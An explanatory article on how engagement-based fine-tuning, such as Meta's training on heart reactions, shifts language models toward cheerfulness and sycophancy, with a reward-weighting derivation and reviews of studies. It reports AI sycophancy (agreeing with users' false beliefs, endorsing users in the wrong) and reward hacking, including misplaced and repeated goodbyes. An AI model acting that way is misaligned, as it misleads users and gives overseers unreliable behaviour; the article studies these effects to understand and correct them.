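# Does fine-tuning a language model for engagement change its default tendencies?

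## Default tendencies and engagement rewards

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests, and this training tends to make them upbeat, friendly and quick to agree. A *default tendency* is what a model usually does when nothing in the prompt asks for it, such as writing in a cheerful tone. Some developers and researchers then train the assistant again on an *engagement reward*, a signal built from audience behaviour such as heart reactions, clicks, replies, return visits or votes. This can make the assistant more cheerful even though cheerfulness is not explicitly part of the reward.

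### From text predictor to assistant

Most developers train language models in roughly the same sequence of steps. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence and then tests each step. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text from a large and varied collection, which produces a *pretrained model* (many papers write "base model"). Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, then trains it on selected pairs of a request and a good answer. In preference training, which comes next, human or machine annotators compare answers to the same request, and the model is trained to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict the annotators' choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)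 trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Some developers add a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

A user might type, "Here is my first poem. It rhymes love with above four times. What do you think?" A pretrained model might continue the poem, invent a second poster with a second question, or reply with a curt put-down, since any of these could follow such a line on the web. An assistant will more likely give the opinion the user asked for and add encouragement the user didn't request, such as "What a heartfelt first poem! The repetition gives it a song-like quality. You might try one or two fresher rhymes."

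Engagement training usually begins after this sequence ends, so the *starting model* (the model just before engagement training) is usually an assistant that already has these habits.

### Cheerfulness and flattery

*Positivity bias* is a tendency to write more positively or encouragingly than the task or the facts call for. *Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a pupil answers 5 to a sum that comes to 6, the reply "Lovely working, you're nearly there, it's 6" is cheerful but still corrects the pupil, while a dry "Yes, 5 is right" is sycophantic without being warm.

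*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) scores agreement and praise separately, so a reply that accepts a user's wrong answer and also praises the user gets a label for each. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given, which excludes cases where the model simply didn't know the answer. Praise can also be excessive when no false claim is involved. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most of the excessive praise was for the outcome of the user's work, as when a model overrates a weak poem.

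Researchers usually measure positivity with a sentiment classifier, a program that rates how positive or negative a passage sounds. They tend to use the looser definition in *CLEAR* (2025), under which model text has a positivity bias if it sounds more positive than human text. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) used a classifier called VADER to compare chatroom conversations generated by eight models with conversations between human crowd workers. The models' conversations scored as more positive in every comparison except the one between OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and one of the two human datasets. The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation.

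Sentiment scores don't measure whether praise is deserved, and a text can gain positive words without becoming much more positive overall. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models' edits to human essays increased positive sentiment by 37–54%, but also increased negative sentiment by 24–38%.

Tests of sycophancy mostly look for agreement that the facts don't support. Yang and colleagues used three:

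- An opinion test gives the model a user's biography and views, then a two-way question on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.
- In SycEval the model first answers a mathematical or medical question. The tester then objects, with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, and counts how often the model drops a right answer for a wrong one.
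- ELEPHANT covers personal advice, where there may be no right answer. A second language model acts as judge and marks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

Cheerfulness is most easily mistaken for flattery on ELEPHANT. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth towards sycophancy, and that replies written to be cold pass it. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) goes further than ELEPHANT by treating the more positive of two replies as the more sycophantic. With such methods, a rise in sycophancy scores after engagement training could reflect only a warmer tone. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed five common approaches to measuring sycophancy and found no study that assessed whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

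### Where sycophancy comes from

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic started this argument in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez's team found that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased this tendency nor removed it.

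nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and got something close to coin-tossing. The original davinci agreed with the user at a rate of 53.7% and the newer davinci-002 at 53.5%. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a figure of 56.7% for pretrained GPT-4. A co-author of the Anthropic paper wondered whether the two analyses had used different statistics, and another reader noticed that the prompts ended differently. nostalgebraist tried both changes and the results barely moved, so the discrepancy stood.

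Later writers mostly blamed preference training, and there is a real case for this view, which Batzner and colleagues even attribute to the 2022 paper. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that optimising a reward increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are disproportionately common among the high-scoring ones. Preference data do favour pleasant answers. Bian and colleagues found preferred answers more positive than rejected ones in both datasets they checked. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice and found more emotional validation and more indirect language in the preferred ones. But it found no difference in how often they accepted the user's framing, which is arguably the measure closest to endorsing a false claim.

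In the autumn of 2026, three groups took measurements at every stage, which the case had lacked. Yang and colleagues tested three open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores in percent.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
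| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On average, the instruction-tuned versions were about as sycophantic as the released ones. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions, and came with the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that followed preference training.

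The rebuttal rows show pretrained models giving way a great deal, but Yao and colleagues found otherwise when they put multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five lineages. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer, whereas the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. The pretrained models did lean towards an answer that someone had named before the question, and more so for a professor than for a stranger with a poor record. That lean is weaker evidence of deference because a sentence that merely mentioned an option had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement. The results probably differ from those of Yang and colleagues because the methods differ. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that also offered justifications and citations.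 Their judge model graded free text, in which pretrained models often ramble, whereas Yao and colleagues read off a single letter.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) has the broadest coverage, with 741 model versions from 30 lineages. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then compared how often the model changed it after the user disagreed and after the user replied neutrally. In most lineages, the model gave way to disagreement before any instruction tuning or preference training. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference between the two rates rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced instruction-style text in the later part of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until instruction tuning. The median change from pretrained to released model was 0.11, with increases in some lineages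 and decreases in others.

So preference training does not look like the main source of sycophancy in these open models. How much pretrained models agree or give way depends on their data and on the test, in ways that nobody has fully explained.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much instruction-tuning data comes from stronger assistants that had preference training of their own. Web text gathered since 2023 also contains plenty of chatbot output. An older model's preference training could therefore still be the indirect cause of a newer model's default tendencies. Averages over ordinary training recipes are also a poor guide to what happens when a reward gives heavy weight to user approval, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

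The stage-by-stage evidence on positivity is thinner and mixed. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a pretrained Qwen3.5 model recognised 19.0% of the research proposals that experts had judged unsound, and the instruction-tuned version recognised 19.2%, so instruction tuning barely changed that kind of optimism. Tone changed more in fiction. In *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continued stories from *The New Yorker*. The share of sentences expressing conflict fell from about 47% in the pretrained model to 7.5% in the last version, compared with about 20% for the human authors. Neutral narration rose from 13% to 45%, while warmth stayed fairly steady after instruction tuning, so the writing became calmer more than happier.

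A model's "default" can mean the pretrained model or the starting model, which is the model as it was just before engagement training. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 71.6% of the time after pretraining and 93.5% at release. If engagement training started from the released model and brought the rate to 85%, agreement would be higher than in the pretrained model but lower than in the starting model. Only the comparison with the starting model isolates the effect of engagement training.

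Further training could change where a model is weak without changing its average score, so an unchanged average doesn't show that its default tendencies stayed the same. Huang and Cai describe two assistants, built on the same pretrained Llama model, that judged a story about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. A user's opposing opinion raised the chance of a flipped verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in one assistant, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in the other.

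### Rewards built from audience behaviour

Engagement rewards are based on different user actions, so they miss different things. The most direct action is a reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes training a chat model to earn more heart reactions, after which its replies had a more positive tone and more exclamation marks. A heart shows that someone liked a reply at that moment, but not whether the reply was correct, and the data leaves out users who never tap one.

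Readers click on a headline or notice before seeing the text behind it, so a reward based on clicks reflects the appeal of the headline or notice but not whether the text delivers what it promised.

Continuation, whether the user sends another message, is easy to log and provides plenty of data. But users may write back because they are enjoying the conversation or because the last answer failed, and a user who got the right answer may leave. Retention, whether users return days or weeks later, comes closer to measuring lasting value. However, the data arrives late, is hard to attribute to any single reply, and doesn't separate usefulness from habit or dependence.

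Simulated votes come from language models that play voters, customers or readers in place of real people. They are cheap and fast to collect, but the models have default tendencies of their own. When Bian and colleagues had models invent characters for their chatrooms, professionals made up between 27% and 62% of the characters, depending on the model, compared with about 10% of the world's workforce. In their tests with one Llama model, the tone became more positive as the group grew beyond five. A text may therefore score well with a simulated audience partly because the model tends to be positive.

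Three questions arise about any model trained on one of these signals:

1. Does its behaviour change on the trained task? An assistant trained on hearts might greet users more brightly in ordinary chat.
2. Is there *spillover*, a change on tasks or prompts unlike those used in training? The same assistant might also start to review computer code more kindly, or accept a wrong date from a user.
3. How much *persistence* does the change have? Later training, an instruction to be blunt, or a deliberate attempt to undo the change might remove it or might only cover it up.

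Most studies of engagement training measure only how the model changes on the trained task. Evidence on whether such changes spread to other tasks or last comes largely from related kinds of narrow training in which the training signal didn't come from an audience, so it applies to engagement rewards by analogy.

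## How a reward shifts a tendency it never names

An assistant can usually answer the same question in many ways, some cheerful and some plain. Training on hearts makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the cheerful ones happen to score better, the assistant becomes more cheerful. For an idealised kind of training, we can use an exact formula for this effect to predict when it should be large, vanish or reverse.

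### The ideal result of training

Developers often train with a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, which here is the starting model. For each prompt, the ideal training run finds the probabilities π that maximise

(average of r(x,y) under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

- x is the prompt and y is a complete answer.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the trained model.
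- r(x,y) is the reward for that answer.
- KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge.
- β is the price of diverging. A large β keeps the trained model close to the starting model, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

The solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all answers, Z(x), gives probabilities that add up to 1. If this solution is called π\*, the quantity to maximise equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second lowers the total unless π equals π\*, so nothing does better than π\*.

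So ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, w = exp(r/β), and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Adding the same bonus to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because the bonus cancels in the rescaling. Only reward differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so if birthday messages attract more hearts than tax questions, that alone won't make the model more cheerful about tax.

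Now let A be a trait of an answer, such as 1 for cheerful and 0 for plain, and let E₀ be an average over the starting model's answers to one prompt. After training, the average of A is E₀[A·w]/E₀[w]. Subtracting the old average gives

change in A = (E₀[A·w] − E₀[A]·E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov(A, w) / E₀[w]

The weights are always positive, so the covariance alone sets the direction. The trait rises if it goes with reward among the starting model's own answers, and falls if it goes against it. Shapira and colleagues prove this as their first theorem and apply it to sycophancy. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a large β in their paper means strong training.)

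### A worked example

Suppose 45% of the starting model's answers to a prompt are cheerful, and each receives 0.61β more reward than any plain answer. Training then gives a cheerful answer exp(0.61) ≈ 1.84 times the weight of a plain one. This raises the odds of a cheerful answer from 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82 to about 1.51, a probability of about 60%. The covariance formula gives the same result. With weights of 1.84 and 1, the covariance is 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.84 ≈ 0.208 and the average weight is 1.378. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a rise of 15 percentage points. If cheerful answers instead receive 0.61β less than plain ones, their odds fall to 0.44 and their share to about 31%.

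The size of the shift also depends on the strength of training. Halving β while keeping the rewards the same multiplies the original odds by 1.84², or about 3.4, and raises the cheerful share to 73%.

If cheerful and plain answers have the same distribution of rewards, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 45%. Equal averages aren't quite enough, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers. The gap in average reward is therefore a safe guide only when training is weak. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this extra weight reverses the direction of change. For example, suppose every cheerful answer earns 1 point, one plain answer in ten earns 5, and the other plain answers earn nothing. Cheerful answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so weak training (β = 5) raises their share slightly, to 46%. With β = 1, the few high-scoring plain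 answers outweigh that advantage, and the cheerful share drops to 12%.

If the starting model never shows the trait, the ideal solution can't introduce it, because zero times any weight is still zero. In practice, language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, so the realistic case is a very rare trait. With the advantage used above, a trait that appears in 1 answer in 10,000 would rise to about 1.8 in 10,000. It would need an advantage of about 9.2β to reach half of all answers.

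The same reward can therefore have very different effects on different starting models. In the "Are you sure?" test by Yao and colleagues, released models gave up between 6% and 52% of even their most firmly held answers, while pretrained models gave up almost none, so a reward that happened to favour giving way would have much more to amplify in the released models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences among 14 assistants, which went along with claims that called for correction at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. If those rates held on every prompt, multiplying the odds by 1.84 would raise the lowest to 0.33% and the highest to 63%.

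Some developers use *rejection sampling*, which means generating several answers and training on the one that scores best. The selection step has its own covariance formula. If U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, picking the best of N answers changes the average of A by N·Cov(A, U^(N−1)). Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a small but consistent advantage in score has the same effect as a large one. If every cheerful answer narrowly beats every plain one, picking the best of two raises the cheerful share from 45% to 70%, and the best of four raises it to 91%.

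### From labellers' choices to the reward

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). The difference in reward is then the log of the odds that they prefer y. Shapira and colleagues apply this model to prompts that contain a false belief, pairing an answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. They prove that if the reward model fits the labellers' choices perfectly, the average reward advantage of agreeing equals the labellers' average log-odds of choosing the answer that agrees.

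If labellers choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time in every such pair, its advantage is ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62. With β = 1, this nearly matches the worked example. With β = 0.1, the same mild preference multiplies the odds of agreement by nearly 490, so almost every answer agrees.

Labellers can prefer agreement in most comparisons without the reward tilting toward it, though. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the remaining tenth are absurd and win 1%. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative because the absurd answers lose so heavily. Another theorem shows that when a reward model fits the choices imperfectly, the tilt survives if the labellers' bias exceeds a bound that grows with the model's average error.

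Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour the answer that matches it. This matters a lot for engagement rewards because hearts, replies and return visits come from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Does the tilt exist, and does it predict anything?

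To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first one. For each prompt, they had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with three open reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, and training a model to raise these scores should make it less sycophantic on those prompts.

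The agreeing answers were written under instructions to support the user, so they may also have sounded more encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tilt could reflect a preference for encouraging answers. This weakens the result as evidence about agreement, but such a preference would still push a model towards positivity bias.

They then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and had a different model answer them, keeping the best of N answers to each prompt. As predicted, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This isn't very surprising, because the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the best answers. The test does show that a tilt measured on scripted answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers, but it involved only selection, not training. In a single comparison that did involve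 training, Shapira and colleagues found that a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of training. They asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. A judge model graded a small Llama model's answers by these rubrics, and the grades were the reward in training. For each of 20 values, they also trained a model on a rubric that favoured the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed wrongly with users on 39.9% of separate test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 percentage points.

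The researchers picked those 20 values as a worst case, searching for ones likely to favour sycophancy. Some of the rubrics also nearly named the trait. The one for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. That fits the covariance account, in which rewarding something pleasant doesn't inherently raise or lower sycophancy.

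If a tilt exists, Shapira and colleagues show how to cancel it with the smallest possible change to the trained model. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β times the log of the ratio between the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, or zero if that is negative. If agreement had the 0.61β advantage from the worked example, the penalty would be 0.61β and the share of agreeing answers would stay at 45%. Calculating this for every prompt is impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

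They haven't tried the correction in training. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit the flaws. The correction also only stops sycophancy from increasing, so an assistant that starts out sycophantic stays that way.

### Why people's approval leans towards agreement

The classic evidence is Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then checked which features predicted the answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But the effects were small, with no feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped.

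They next wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and scored possible replies with the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. A persuasive sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was rather unfair, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

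Bhattacharjee and colleagues rechecked the preference data in October 2026, separating warranted agreement from unwarranted. They measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with people who were right. This seriously weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery, though a reward model could still learn from such data to favor agreement in general.

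When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. We would expect roughly this pattern if people are most biased when judging replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the pattern only weakly supports that conjecture.

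Comparing two answers side by side doesn't directly measure whether people would come back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments on this question with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or a critical assistant over eight turns.

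Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar questions. In the live chats, people who received endorsing replies felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. So a reward based on ratings or return visits could favour replies that leave users with worse judgement.

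One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied the tone, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect of its own on quality ratings or on the intention to return. In this setting, endorsement rather than warmth made people want to return, which suggests that a retention reward might increase sycophancy more reliably than cheerfulness. Rewarding hearts may have a different effect, since tone became more positive after Meta trained on them.

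Cheng and colleagues measured whether participants intended to return after a single session, and actual return visits could differ. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the gap is between endorsement and criticism. Still, there is plenty of room for an engagement reward to change how often assistants endorse users. The 11 assistants in the study endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of the Reddit disputes where the community had ruled against the user, and a given multiplier on the odds changes a rate most when it starts near half.

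### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the reward as known, but a developer usually has only a reward model's estimate of it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions where each ranked the right answer first when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, they favored that answer in 24–63% of cases. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the part of each model's internal activity that tracked agreement, but this also made the models less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right.

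They found errors on other traits too. When a correct answer came with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such a score could make an assistant sound more certain, even if the audience never cared about certainty. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. *Over-optimisation* means training so hard on a reward model that its score rises while progress toward the real goal stalls or reverses. The covariance formula still holds in these cases, but it applies to the reward model's score, including its errors.

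Real training also stops early, whereas Shapira and colleagues' theorems about labellers assume unlimited comparison data and their solution for the trained model assumes a perfect optimiser. In the rubric experiment, the gap in wrongful agreement grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. The result also depends on the method and the starting model. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of several answers from an older Claude model, the chosen answers less often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. That kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning.

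Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes its replies to birthday messages more cheerful can therefore also make it more cheerful on prompts where cheerfulness earns no extra reward. The size of this effect depends on how the network generalises, so only experiments can determine it.

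## Meta AI trained on heart reactions

Meta trained its own chatbot, Meta AI, with an engagement reward and tested the results on live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which Meta published in May 2025, describes how its researchers built the reward from heart reactions. A user gives a heart by pressing and holding a reply and then selecting the emoji, and only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The resulting models were more cheerful and had an odd habit of saying goodbye.

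### Choosing the signal

The researchers wanted a signal that was clearly positive, common enough to train on and linked to lasting satisfaction. To check the link, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. If the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

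The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts would make anyone stay, because people who like a chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Even if it did, raising the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, the largest change Meta achieved, would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

### Predicting hearts

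The researchers built a dataset of one million examples from real conversations. Each contained up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply, with a label for whether the reply got a heart. Users normally heart about 0.1% of replies, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in the dataset. They then trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart.

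Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, including nearly all of Meta AI's good answers. Ordinary preference data pairs answers to the same prompt, but these examples weren't paired, so a reward model can predict hearts partly from the preceding conversation. A user who has just said thank you is probably more likely to tap a heart than one trying to fix a spreadsheet, whatever the reply. That part of the prediction is useless for training because it is the same for every reply to a given prompt.

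The researchers were aware of this problem and ran a side experiment on public preference data from Anthropic. They kept one answer from each pair at random, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a reward model trained on the pairs. This test was rather easy, though, because choosing at random made each prompt equally likely to come with either label, so the prompt alone didn't help predict the label. In the heart data, the prompt can help predict the label because some kinds of conversation attract many more hearts than others.

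Ten earlier versions of the chatbot provide better evidence. The researchers had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared its average predicted score with the change in the rate of heart reactions when Meta had tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95. Since every version answered the same prompts, the differences in score must have come from the answers. Ten versions is a small sample, but the reward model does seem to have learned something about which answers people like.

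Much of what the reward model learned was about tone. The hearted replies that the researchers read included encouraging messages, happy endings to conversations, and factual answers that users apparently took to be correct. The replies that the model scored highest were full of emotion and empathy, and many were farewells. One ends, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved."

The reward model was poor at separating factual from non-factual answers. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely heart a refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward for that problem. They concluded that the heart model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

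### Three versions of the chatbot

Meta started with an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and trained three versions of it, using one reward model for helpfulness, one for safety and one for predicted hearts. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the "baseline" version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

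Each objective had its own set of prompts, and the prompts for heart reactions came from real use of the chatbot. Training used a form of rejection sampling with four answers per prompt and a KL penalty, and ran for roughly 10,000 steps of 128 examples.

The baseline had the same training as the other two versions, except for the heart reward. Comparing the three versions with each other isolates the effect of that reward better than comparing them with the starting model, because the helpfulness and safety training may also have changed the tone.

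Meta then ran an *A/B test*, randomly assigning users to the three versions and comparing how they behaved. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the test results with Meta's measurements on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Replies that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
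| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Per million replies, the moderate version earned about 97 more hearts than the baseline's 1,000, and the aggressive version about 280 more.

The aggressive version's larger increase is well supported, but the moderate version's may not be statistically significant. Meta calculated a p-value of 0.034 for the moderate version by treating every prompt as independent, even though the experiment assigned whole users to a version. Someone who likes giving hearts may give several, so outcomes for the same user tend to be correlated. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018), a guide to analysing A/B tests, shows that if every user sends m prompts and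 the outcomes for one user have correlation ρ, the true variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance under independence. With five prompts per user, a correlation of just over 0.04 would be enough to make the moderate version's gain insignificant at the usual 5% level. The standard error would have to triple to make the aggressive version's gain insignificant.

Meta also compared only one trained model at each weight on the heart reward, so some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs. However, the rate of heart reactions rose with the weight, as would be expected if the reward caused the differences.

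The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were also most common in the training data.

### A brighter tone and more goodbyes

The most visible change was in tone. A sentiment classifier scored the replies as more positive, and the researchers noticed more cheerful language and more exclamation marks when reading them. Length fell by 2% in the aggressive version and rose by 1% in the moderate one, so the extra cheer didn't simply come from longer replies.

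In one of the paper's examples, a user expresses gratitude. The baseline wishes the user a wonderful rest of the day, which is already quite warm. The higher-scoring reply adds, "May you have a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity." The researchers chose examples with large differences in predicted hearts, so a typical pair of replies probably differed less.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They said goodbye more often too, most often when the user's message was unclear or contained no real request. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version answers several messages of gibberish in a row with "Bye!" and an offer of future help.

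People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, when a chatbot is also likely to say goodbye. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, although the success of the conversation may have caused both the goodbye and the heart. The reward model learned this association, so training favored goodbyes in conversations that had barely begun. Training probably made follow-up questions less common because people tend to answer a question rather than give it a heart.

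The reward model's input included the earlier turns, so in principle it could have learned that farewells get hearts only when the user is leaving. But the older chatbot presumably seldom said goodbye to someone who had just said hello, so the data would contain few misplaced farewells from which the model could learn that users don't like them.

Meta's researchers call the goodbyes reward hacking and report it as visible only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version seems to show it too. The share of its replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled, and the misplaced farewell to a greeting comes from a comparison between the moderate version and the baseline. The researchers saw the same goodbye repeated turn after turn only in the aggressive version.

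Goodbyes probably account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If the additional messages with "bye" were also twice as likely as average to get a heart, the increase in such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the overall heart rate by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. Farewells without the word "bye" could add to this. The researchers suspect the brighter tone made users more engaged, which is plausible, but they didn't test tone separately from the other changes.

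The reward model still predicted what users liked after the training. The average predicted score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, and actual heart reactions rose too. The helpfulness score fell as predicted hearts rose, so this counts as over-optimisation only if the real goal was a more useful chatbot.

For future work, the researchers suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye could then still earn the reward when the user is leaving, but probably not in reply to a greeting. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later Meta paper, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that thumbs-up reactions also cluster at the end of conversations. They judged reward models trained on such signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

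### The costs in helpfulness and safety

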